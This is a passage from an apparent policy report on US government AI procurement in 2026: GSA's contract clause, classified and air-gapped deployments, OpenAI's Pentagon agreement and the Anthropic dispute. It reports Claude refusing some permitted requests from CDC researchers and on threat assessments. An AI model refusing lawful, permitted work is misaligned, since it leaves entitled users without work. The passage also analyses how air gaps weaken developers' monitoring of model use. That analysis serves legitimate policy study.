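Other evidence supports Tillipman's view. Wilkinson reported that agencies were dealing with dependence on the promotional prices, and pointed to a contract the health department awarded to Anthropic without competition. FedScoop cited a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organization had not approved. If an agency dropped a popular product, its staff might therefore keep using it without the contract's protections.

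The adoption figures don't settle who gained, because most of them count access rather than use. Government Executive's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026) reported in May that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making AI products available to about 3.4 million people. That total includes people who have never used the products and so aren't locked in to them. Anthropic has said more about use, reporting that weekly users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and October and that use in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. But it published no starting numbers, so the eightfold rise could mean 8,000 people or 800,000.

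Government Executive reported that only several thousand employees had used USAi, GSA's shared platform for trying out AI models, in its first nine months. Agencies using a platform the government controls could switch models with less disruption. But most of the access GSA counted came through the companies' own products, where the seller keeps users' saved work and users get used to the seller's product.

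GSA presents the absence of commitments as protection for agencies, but it also weakens GSA's negotiating position. Although a buyer that promises nothing can leave at any time, it has no guaranteed volume to offer in exchange for a demanding condition. GSA can still refuse to renew a listing, which would matter to a developer that expected $670 million a year from governments. The cheapest alternatives are temporary, however. The nominal prices from Google, xAI and Perplexity are all due to end by March 2027, well before either token agreement does. If nothing similar replaces them, agencies will have fewer cheap alternatives in the next round of negotiations.

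## What terms can a government buyer write into an AI contract?

While GSA was negotiating prices with AI companies one at a time, it was also drafting a standard clause for all of them. It published a first version on 6 March 2026, a second on 17 June and a final text on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October. While drafting it, GSA dropped several conditions, including a right to use developers' models for any legal purpose, which developers had most reason to resist.

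The clause is numbered 552.239-7001 in GSA's purchasing rules. Since June it has covered only large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of standing contracts that agencies order from. Under the March plan, companies in the catalog would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026).

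### The policy above the clause

GSA was carrying out White House policy. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies manage their spending, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires them to assess its impact. M-25-22, on buying AI, favors American systems, warns against dependence on one seller, and tells agencies to set clear requirements that make it easy for companies to offer their best products.

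In July 2025 the president signed an order against "ideological biases or social agendas" in the AI models that agencies buy. In December, OMB followed with guidance that required documentation and disclosures from AI contractors and told agencies to revise their purchasing policies (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA therefore had to write a neutrality term into its contracts, whether or not the term was workable.

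### What GSA asked for in March

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of its seller's or developer's "discretionary policies". The Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic over a similar demand, and GSA was proposing to make such terms standard for every seller.

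The license had two limits that critics often overlooked. First, sellers did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can restrict a model by training it to refuse certain requests, or by adding filters and usage rules on top. The draft seems to have covered only the filters and rules, so a developer could arguably have kept a restriction by training it into the model. Second, the license, including its "any lawful" term, was a default that a seller could change for a particular order, but only if the agency agreed.

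GSA also wanted terms that few commercial customers would ask for. Its clause banned foreign AI systems and any AI components that "non-U.S. entities" made, developed or controlled. It made contractors responsible for every company whose AI they relied on, and it took precedence over the seller's own terms wherever the two conflicted.

GSA released this draft in a notice about the next update to its catalog and gave companies two weeks to respond. On 19 March, the day before the deadline, it extended the comment period by two weeks and removed the clause from that update (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026). The June draft appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with a comment period of nearly seven weeks.

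| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model processes government data | Those in which a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data directly |
| License | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes and scope of the contract | No reported change from June |
| Seller's conflicting terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails, but not over laws or mandatory contract clauses |
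| Foreign technology | Banned, including components | Preference for US-controlled models | Same preference, with exceptions for open-source parts |
| Neutrality | Truthful and nonpartisan, with diversity policies named as a "dogma" | Same principles without that example | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Training on government data | Banned | Banned | Banned unless the contract allows it |
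| Right to suspend use | Until the seller fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |

### What GSA gave up, and who objected

In June, GSA limited the license to each contract's purposes and scope, and to the model's commercially available features. Mondaq (2026), which compares the June and September texts point by point, lists no later change to the license, so the narrower version probably remains.

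That change also greatly weakened the rule that the clause overrides a seller's own terms, though the rule survived. The clause overrides a developer's usage policy only where the two conflict. Under the March draft, almost any usage restriction would have conflicted with the right to every lawful use. Under the narrower license, a ban on using the model to track individuals, for example, would conflict only if an agency wrote tracking into its order. The two sides would then argue over that order, where the developer can see what it is agreeing to.

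The ban on foreign components was the easiest to criticize. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, pointed out that even US firms use cloud data centers abroad, foreign training data, overseas staff and open-source code from around the world. A literal reading of the ban might have excluded every frontier model. GSA replaced it with a duty to "maximize" the use of models that US companies develop and run free of foreign control. Under the final text, contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified a model to meet a foreign government's request or requirements.

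The fight over responsibility for other companies' AI lasted longer, because many contractors only build on a developer's model. Mondaq's article on the March draft describes a hypothetical 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to guarantee that its AI developer followed the clause, although it got the model through a standard online agreement that it couldn't negotiate. GSA's own leverage would not have helped. If the company paid the developer a hypothetical $100,000 a year, the developer would rather lose that money than change how it handles everyone's data.

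The June draft divided suppliers into four roles with separate duties, but few were satisfied with it. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the coalition argued that contractors could not guarantee that another company's model was neutral or stop that company's staff from reviewing content. It asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when a developer refused to cooperate. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause, partly because the company believed the agency had no authority to issue a government-wide rule.

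Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, objected to applying these duties to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that publishes such a model may never see government data and may not know that a contractor is using its work. The PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, also called these duties unworkable.

GSA largely accepted this argument. Under the final text, duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Contractors must make their "best efforts" to vet those subcontractors and can rely on their written assurances, but they remain responsible for carrying out the clause. GSA also exempted models from the rules on foreign control if the developer publishes the code and training data, not just the weights.

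Four groups, including the civil liberties organizations Electronic Frontier Foundation and Center for Democracy & Technology, focused their criticism on the June draft's "unbiased AI principles", which required a model to be a nonpartisan tool free of ideological dogma. The final clause instead asks for "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about the dollar deals, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the old requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

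Some of the old wording remains. Agencies can still ask for documents on how a company tests its model against the unbiased AI principles, and the government may check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant and that people could read it very differently. An official who disliked a model's answers on a political subject could still use the phrase to pressure the seller.

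### What survived

Contractors cannot use government data to train or improve their models unless the contract allows it. This matters because agency staff may paste tax records or unpublished policy drafts into the models, but developers already make similar promises to business customers. In September, GSA made the term easier to accept by letting contractors keep general improvements that don't draw on or reveal government data.

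The final text also protects information about patterns of use. Tillipman had told a GSA hearing in July that these patterns could reveal what an agency was working on, even if no single record did, and GSA adopted a definition close to hers. For example, a sudden burst of questions about one country's banks might reveal that the Treasury was preparing sanctions, even to someone who never saw the questions.

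Contractors must report a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it if it may affect government data, and send daily updates until they resolve it. The June version would have covered any incident at any company handling the data, even if the data was never at risk. Companies that already report to FedRAMP, the US scheme that authorizes cloud services for unclassified federal data, can send the same report to GSA.

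According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contract Clause* (2026), a contractor must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, and must tell the agency within five business days of learning that a developer has decided to retire one. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* says the contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes it less truthful, so an agency might use the changed model for a week before finding out. Developers seem to have kept control over when they update their models, but they owe the government information about the updates.

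GSA weakened the human oversight requirement. In March it wanted a record of which model handled each request and why, with links to every source the system consulted. The final text requires "commercially reasonable means" for people to oversee the system, intervene and trace what it did. If the system works in several steps, it must provide a summary of the steps it records. MeriTalk notes that the terms do not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, which developers could not reliably give.

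GSA kept its right to run automated tests on a model at any time. Under the March text, contractors had to provide tools for these tests, while the government could keep its questions and methods secret. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the tests, but also harder for them to challenge an unfair result.

Both drafts let the government suspend its use of a model until the seller fixed its performance, but the final text lets it do so "at any time", without showing a fault. This adds little for agencies that pay by the token, which can already stop whenever they like, but it matters more to agencies that have committed money in advance.

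GSA also capped what a contractor may have to pay for removing the system if GSA ends the contract for cause. The cap is 25% of the value of the affected order. For the invented agency with a token bill of $73,500 a year, the cap on a one-year order would be about $18,400.

Rules that make it easier to leave a supplier may give the government more leverage later than any right to punish one. Contractors must let agencies export their data in open or standard formats and must not seriously hinder a move to another service. If automatic export of saved projects cut the $100,000 switching cost in the earlier example by 30%, the agency's threat to leave would be more credible. Staff would still need time to learn a new product, whatever the contract said.

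### How the clause binds without a formal rule

Federal agencies buy under a common regulation, and GSA adds its own. Changing either one normally takes a formal rulemaking, with a published proposal and public comment. A class deviation lets an agency depart from its regulation immediately for a whole category of contracts. The Trump administration has relied on class deviations in its overhaul of federal purchasing. The Department of Commerce (2025) describes guidance that gave agencies 30 days to issue their own deviations after receiving each new piece of model text.

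GSA's clause applies to solicitations issued since 19 October, and purchasing officers may add it to older contracts. GSA planned to put it into the Schedule catalog through an update on 6 November and then change existing catalog contracts in bulk. The clause doesn't govern contracts that the Pentagon or other agencies write for themselves, although agencies across the government order through GSA.

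GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of comments. In mid-November the rulemaking was still separate from the deviation, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). Until the rulemaking ends, GSA can rescind the clause by memo and could presumably tighten it the same way. A developer that accepted the September terms has little assurance that the March license won't return.

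European public buyers also have standard terms for AI, which depend less on bargaining. The European Commission's Public Buyers Community updated its voluntary model contract clauses in March 2025, with one version for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk and a lighter one for the rest. Like GSA's clause, the model clauses cover human oversight, documentation and record-keeping, but they leave intellectual property, payment and liability to the rest of the contract.

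The high-risk version largely follows duties that the AI Act places on sellers. A company that will have to meet those duties anyway loses little by promising them to a customer, so even a small town can insist on them. GSA had no comparable law behind most of its clause, so it had to win developers' agreement by offering them business.

### Weak leverage or better drafting?

Some of GSA's retreat was better drafting and gave up little that GSA needed. GSA still aimed to limit foreign control, but it replaced a ban that few companies could have complied with by a preference and a duty to disclose. It also moved responsibility for data to the companies that hold the data.

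The license is harder to explain that way, because its wording was clear and a developer could have complied by relaxing its usage rules. GSA still dropped it. GSA had little to threaten developers with. Anthropic earned less than 1% of its revenue from government contracts, and some companies told GSA that they might have to sell to agencies through other channels if it kept its terms, so losing a place in GSA's catalog would not have meant losing the government as a customer.

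But GSA may not have wanted the license very much. A civilian agency that summarizes benefit claims or drafts letters will seldom run into a developer's usage policy, so the right to override one is worth little to it. The public record doesn't show whether GSA dropped the term because of weak leverage or weak interest. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had tried to improve "commercial workability", which fits either explanation.

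Harsh enforcement also worked against GSA. Mondaq's article on the March draft notes that OMB has called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". That could expose a contractor that breaks the terms to the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses plus penalties. Suppose a contractor bills $10 million, earns a $1 million profit, and sees a 5% chance that a court will find it broke its promise of neutrality and count the full $10 million as the loss. Its expected cost is $1.5 million, more than its profit, so it should turn the work down. If clearer wording cuts the chance to 1%, the expected cost falls to $300,000, so the contract is worth signing.

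The threat of damages raises c, the cost of accepting a condition in the earlier formula, because only a company that signs can break the contract. A buyer with little leverage therefore does better to ask for things a seller can measure and control, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours, than for a model with no ideology.

Anthropic agreed on its token discount with GSA eight days after the final clause took effect. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, so it would have had great difficulty signing on the March terms. GSA would then have had one less seller competing with OpenAI.

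## What can a government require of AI on classified and air-gapped networks?

GSA had to bargain over its clause with companies that could reach federal agencies through other channels, but developers have no other channel for classified work. Only the government can decide which information is secret, who may see it, which buildings may hold it and which computer systems may process it. A developer that wants its model to handle military secrets needs the government's permission on each of these points.

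The government can set conditions that every seller must meet to enter classified and air-gapped networks. But it can't make a developer want to enter, and for much of 2026 the Pentagon depended on a developer that had rejected its terms.

### The Pentagon's levels

The Pentagon adds its own security requirements to FedRAMP's. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes them in a guide for cloud companies, the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), which sorts data into Impact Levels by sensitivity. According to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, any cloud service that holds Pentagon data must meet these requirements, and DISA grants a "provisional authorization" only after the company has shown that it does.

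| Impact Level | Data | Nearest FedRAMP standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity unclassified information | Moderate |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records | Roughly High |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | Roughly High, with further Pentagon requirements |
| 6 | Information classified up to Secret | None |
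| 7 | "Highly restricted" data | None |

DISA dropped Levels 1 and 3 in an earlier revision, leaving Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported. The Pentagon nevertheless uses "Impact Level 7" in its announcements. The table's description of that level comes from Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

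The step from Impact Level 5 to 6 matters most, because FedRAMP does not cover classified data. Level 5 already requires companies to run systems from US territory and under the control of US citizens, according to Continuum GRC's *FedRAMP and DoD Impact Levels*.

### How a model gets in

A developer first needs an authorized place to run its model. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes its DISA authorization as reusable, so a new military customer doesn't have to assess Amazon from scratch, though it must still authorize the system it builds there. A developer without an authorized cloud can rent space in someone else's. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that Claude would run inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own government cloud, and said in May 2024 that it had put GPT-4 on a top-secret version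 with no internet connection. Google has its own cloud, and Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* lists approvals at Levels 2, 4 and 5. For classified work, Google sells hardware that runs Gemini in the customer's building without a link to Google.

The people who install and repair the model also need security clearances. The government does the background checks and can refuse or revoke a clearance, so a developer can't get cleared staff just by paying more.

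The customer then tests and approves the finished system, which can take longer than negotiating the contract. Even for unclassified work, the Pentagon approved ChatGPT only after months of security testing (Tucker (2026), *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI portal, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI had signed its agreement for classified networks six months earlier. A signed agreement is therefore little evidence that soldiers can already use a model.

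The developer must also deliver the model's weights. Ordinary customers never receive these, because they send requests to servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. An isolated network needs its own copy, and anyone who stole that copy could run the model without the developer. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* calls the weights of unreleased models high-value targets and warns that even air-gapped nuclear weapons systems are not immune to cyberattack. So the developer also has reason to ask about the government's security.

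Each new version of a model has to be transferred onto the network in the same way, and the government may test it again before anyone uses it. The copy on a classified network therefore tends to be older than the one the public uses.

### What an air gap does to control

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to the developer. The Pentagon's SIPRNet, for classified information, and JWICS, for top-secret material, are air-gapped, while NIPRNet, for unclassified work, is connected to the internet. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* cites a WIRED investigation into a contractor who allegedly connected a personal Claude account to a system on NIPRNet, where the AI agent ran for about two months. SIPRNet's lack of an internet connection would have prevented this. Accenture says independent investigators found the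 allegations meritless.

On a connected service, a developer can see signs of misuse, block requests with filters, suspend an account or quickly replace the model. On an air-gapped network, it can do none of these unless it has people or software inside the network. One issue in Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon was whether the company could alter a model it had already delivered.

Contract terms still apply on these networks, but they are hard to enforce because the developer can see little of how its model is used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contract bars a use worth 10 to a military command, and that the developer would respond to a breach by withholding its next model, a loss of 40 to the Pentagon. If the developer has a three in four chance of finding out, the expected loss from a breach is 30, well above the 10 the use is worth, so the command has good reason to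 comply. If an air gap cuts that chance to one in ten, the expected loss is only 4. Commands also follow contracts out of habit and on legal advice, but the developer itself can do little to deter a breach.

A developer may know little about how the military uses its model. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he didn't know whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. The air gap may not be the only reason, since Palantir's software also stood between Anthropic and the people using Claude.

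Refusals that a developer trains into a model's weights are harder to evade because they are part of the model. But they depend only on what appears in a request. An analyst who asks for a summary of 500 intercepted messages may not say whose messages they are, and the text may not show that a court order was missing.

The Pentagon has tried to reduce these refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a public-records lawsuit, that called for a model from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The document's status is unclear, because the lawsuit had asked only for signed contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the document was one, then withdrew the confirmation hours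 later. If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals and then dropped the request.

Cleared staff can restore some of the developer's lost ability to detect breaches. In the invented example, they would need to raise the chance of discovery to one in four to make a breach no longer worthwhile. But an engineer who sees a model misused on a secret network can lawfully describe it only to people cleared to hear it, who may not include the developer's own managers.

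The government gets a copy of the model that the developer can't switch off remotely. The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after its talks with Anthropic collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Holding its own copy of a model also improves the government's position in a negotiation. The hypothetical ministry that stood to lose 40 by walking away from its developer might lose only 10 at first if it had its own copy and a license to keep using it. But the copy doesn't improve, so once newer models are clearly better, the ministry needs the developer again or has to pay for the switch it put off.

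### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI has published more about its classified agreement than any other company on the Pentagon's list. It reached the deal on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and explained it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said it would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those made by a "social credit" system.

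The contract wording is looser than that list. It permits "all lawful purposes" with some restrictions. The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But US Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in a letter to Hegseth, pointed out that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon directive requiring that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive.

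OpenAI answers that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It dates the directive in a sentence about testing weapons systems, but the sentence containing the limit refers to law and policy without a date. Whether the limit would still apply under a new directive depends on wording OpenAI didn't quote.

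The surveillance term changed within days. The original barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information," but the Pentagon could have argued that data on open sale wasn't private, even if an analyst used the model to search purchased phone location records for phones that had been at a protest. An amendment of 2 March prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service without a new agreement. The new wording covers only "intentional" surveillance and doesn't clearly address data about Americans that the military collects while watching someone else, which Warren also asked about.

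OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards. The model runs only in the cloud, never on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI operates the filters and can update them, and cleared engineers and safety researchers work with the military. OpenAI says this lets it check independently that the military respects its limits. If the arrangement works as described, it restores much of the oversight that a classified network's isolation would remove.

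The company argues that a cloud-only model can't power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need to run the model on board. That is a fair point about a drone that has lost its radio link, but it is weaker for a weapon that stays connected, because a model on a distant server could pick a target and send the coordinates. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude for "target identification" in Iran. That is a step short of picking a target and sending the coordinates, but it doesn't require a model on board either.

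Outsiders can verify some of this. The Intercept obtained a contract amendment dated 27 February that provides for OpenAI engineers at combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings." The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The engineers are there both to help the military use the system and to monitor it, and no public information shows how they divide their time or what happens when the two jobs conflict.

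### The other agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, said the companies would deploy their products at Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use" and listed no limits.

Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* cites a report by The Information that Google's deal covers "any lawful government purpose." GSA had dropped a nearly identical phrase from its civilian clause. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that several of the companies have said the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. These statements may describe contract terms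 or only what the companies expect.

| Developer | Agreement for classified use | Permitted use | Usage limits | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Through Palantir, announced November 2024 | Within Anthropic's limits | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Not public |
| OpenAI | 27 February 2026 | All lawful purposes | Three, partly tied to existing law and policy | Cloud only, OpenAI's filters, cleared staff |
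| xAI | February 2026, then May | Lawful operational use | None announced by the Pentagon | Not public |
| Google | Reported in April 2026, announced in May | Any lawful government purpose, by press report | None announced by the Pentagon | Not public |
| Nvidia | May 2026 | Lawful operational use | None announced by the Pentagon | Pentagon can inspect and modify the open models |
| Reflection | May 2026 | Lawful operational use | None announced by the Pentagon | No public model as of July |

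Warren asked in her letter whether all eight companies had accepted identical terms and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them wording that it denied Anthropic. She wrote that neither Congress nor the public had seen the details two months after the announcement. The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI papers it received, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

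Nvidia's Nemotron models are open, so the Pentagon can change them. A usage limit on them would depend entirely on the Pentagon's good faith. The Pentagon could retrain a model to refuse less, keep it indefinitely and never tell Nvidia.

By September 2026 the military was using ChatGPT and Grok on Maven, a Palantir system for which it had previously used Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In November he told CNBC that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude "for sort of war activities," which doesn't rule out that copies of it remain.

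The original 2025 agreements also gave the Pentagon access to the companies' expertise. The Intercept's documents show that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to brief officials on how their models were performing and where the technology was heading, to forecast risks, and to take part in simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on military missions and threats. Neither side needed much leverage, since both could use what they learned. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast the dangers of their own products.

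### A model on the state's own machine

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, runs an OpenAI model on Venado, a supercomputer the government owns. The laboratory announced the plan in January 2025, and OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" (OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*). The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network that year. By 28 August, Venado was running o3, a model trained to reason through problems in steps (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

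Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each combining a general processor with one suited to AI. Scientists from the Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories share it, and they planned to use o3 for research on how plutonium ages and on protection against biological threats. The laboratory called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 to the public earlier that month.

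Here the government doesn't need a cloud company's permission to keep the model running, and OpenAI can't suspend the service by closing an account. OpenAI still decides whether the laboratory gets a newer model. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has published the usage terms, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI kept any right to object to particular research or what would happen to the weights if the partnership ended.

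A government can also gain leverage by supplying its own chips. The earlier $30 million contract gave the government $5 million of leverage because the developer could earn $25 million elsewhere. Suppose $20 million of those outside earnings came from the developer's chips. If the government supplies the computers, the developer can still earn that $20 million and gives up only $5 million of other business. Even if the government then pays just $15 million, because it is no longer buying chip time, the developer will accept a condition costing up to $10 million. The government pays the developer half as much and has twice the leverage, but it must also pay for the computers, and the example works only if the developer's chips would otherwise be busy.

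The computing power at Los Alamos was probably small by OpenAI's standards. The laboratory's Venado supercomputer can run a model for a few thousand scientists but is far too small to train a frontier one, so the laboratory wasn't supplying anything OpenAI lacked. OpenAI was more likely attracted by the chance to show that its models could do serious science and by its relationship with the nuclear laboratories, which had already helped it assess its models' abilities.

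### Who has leverage when few suppliers are authorized?

Before February 2026 the entry rules worked against the Pentagon, because few companies had completed the process and Claude was among the few frontier models available in classified settings. Michael has since said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model," whichever company made it. More than six months after the break, about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved.

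Anthropic got less out of this than it might have because the Pentagon already had working copies of Claude. Its refusal to accept new terms affected the next agreement and the next model but didn't stop current operations, which gave the Pentagon time to bring in rivals. Officials also hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites.

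The market is less competitive than the list of eight companies suggests. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter mainly as hosts, Nvidia is strongest in chips, and Reflection had no public model when the Pentagon chose it. That left the Pentagon with OpenAI, Google and xAI for frontier models. Three suppliers are much better than one, particularly since Maven users have now tried models from two of them. Michael said the users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he had good reason to praise the replacements.

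Once a developer has paid to enter classified work, the government gains bargaining power. Suppose clearances, staff and a separate system cost $15 million, the contract brings in $30 million, and the same people and chips could earn $10 million elsewhere. Before investing, the developer expects to make $15 million from the deal, so it will accept a condition costing up to $5 million. Once it has spent the $15 million, it can't recover that money by leaving, so the limit rises to $20 million. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A developer can protect itself by settling the usage terms before it invests. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the Pentagon asked it to change terms it had already agreed to.

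A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, though, can easily give up $15 million. Reflection, which had no public product, had more reason to accept whatever the Pentagon proposed. The hold-up problem is therefore worst for the small suppliers that the Pentagon needs least.

The Pentagon can insist on the requirements that come with secrecy, such as cleared staff and government testing, because every serious seller expects them. It has had less success with demands about what a model will do. Anthropic refused to give up its limits, and OpenAI says it kept control of its filters and rejected proposed wording on refusals. OpenAI also says several other developers share its main limits. If OpenAI and Google both held to those limits in the next negotiation, xAI would be the only current frontier supplier the Pentagon could turn to.

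## What happened when the Pentagon used its buying power against Anthropic?

In 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it would not drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon could have simply bought from someone else, but the administration also tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and every business that sells to the military. The courts have since blocked most of this effort and upheld part of it.

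Most of the undisputed facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

### Two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a looser usage policy than the one for commercial customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance with those limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

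In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. The Pentagon got most of what it asked for through ordinary bargaining, before anyone made a threat.

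Hegseth then made the demand a general policy. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a term, only the law limits what the military may do with a model, regardless of the developer's own policy. Having a general rule also made it harder for his negotiators to give way, since an exception for Anthropic would encourage other developers to ask for one.

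Anthropic defended its limit on weapons by arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address." For example, an officer may lawfully read a stranger's public posts. A model could read everyone's posts, match them to property records and news photographs, and produce a file on each person in a city, and each step might also be lawful. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the limits were based on what the company knew about how its models behave, not on doubts about military expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

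The Pentagon's argument was partly about authority. Congress and the president decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier whose terms are stricter than the law gets an unelected say in those decisions. The practical argument is stronger, because a commander can't rely on a tool that might refuse a lawful task or whose maker might object halfway through. The limits were also unclear in places. If a drone picks a target and a soldier has ten seconds to cancel the strike, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the weapon is fully autonomous.

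Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to a military planner, having to call for an exception looks a lot like a company veto.

The Pentagon could also point to a few incidents. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appeals court record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive then asked a military software vendor about Claude's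 use in an operation, which press reports in the record identify as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

Lin gave these incidents little weight. Anthropic had fixed the problem at the disease agency. Nothing in the record showed what the executive was worried about or that Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

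### The ultimatum

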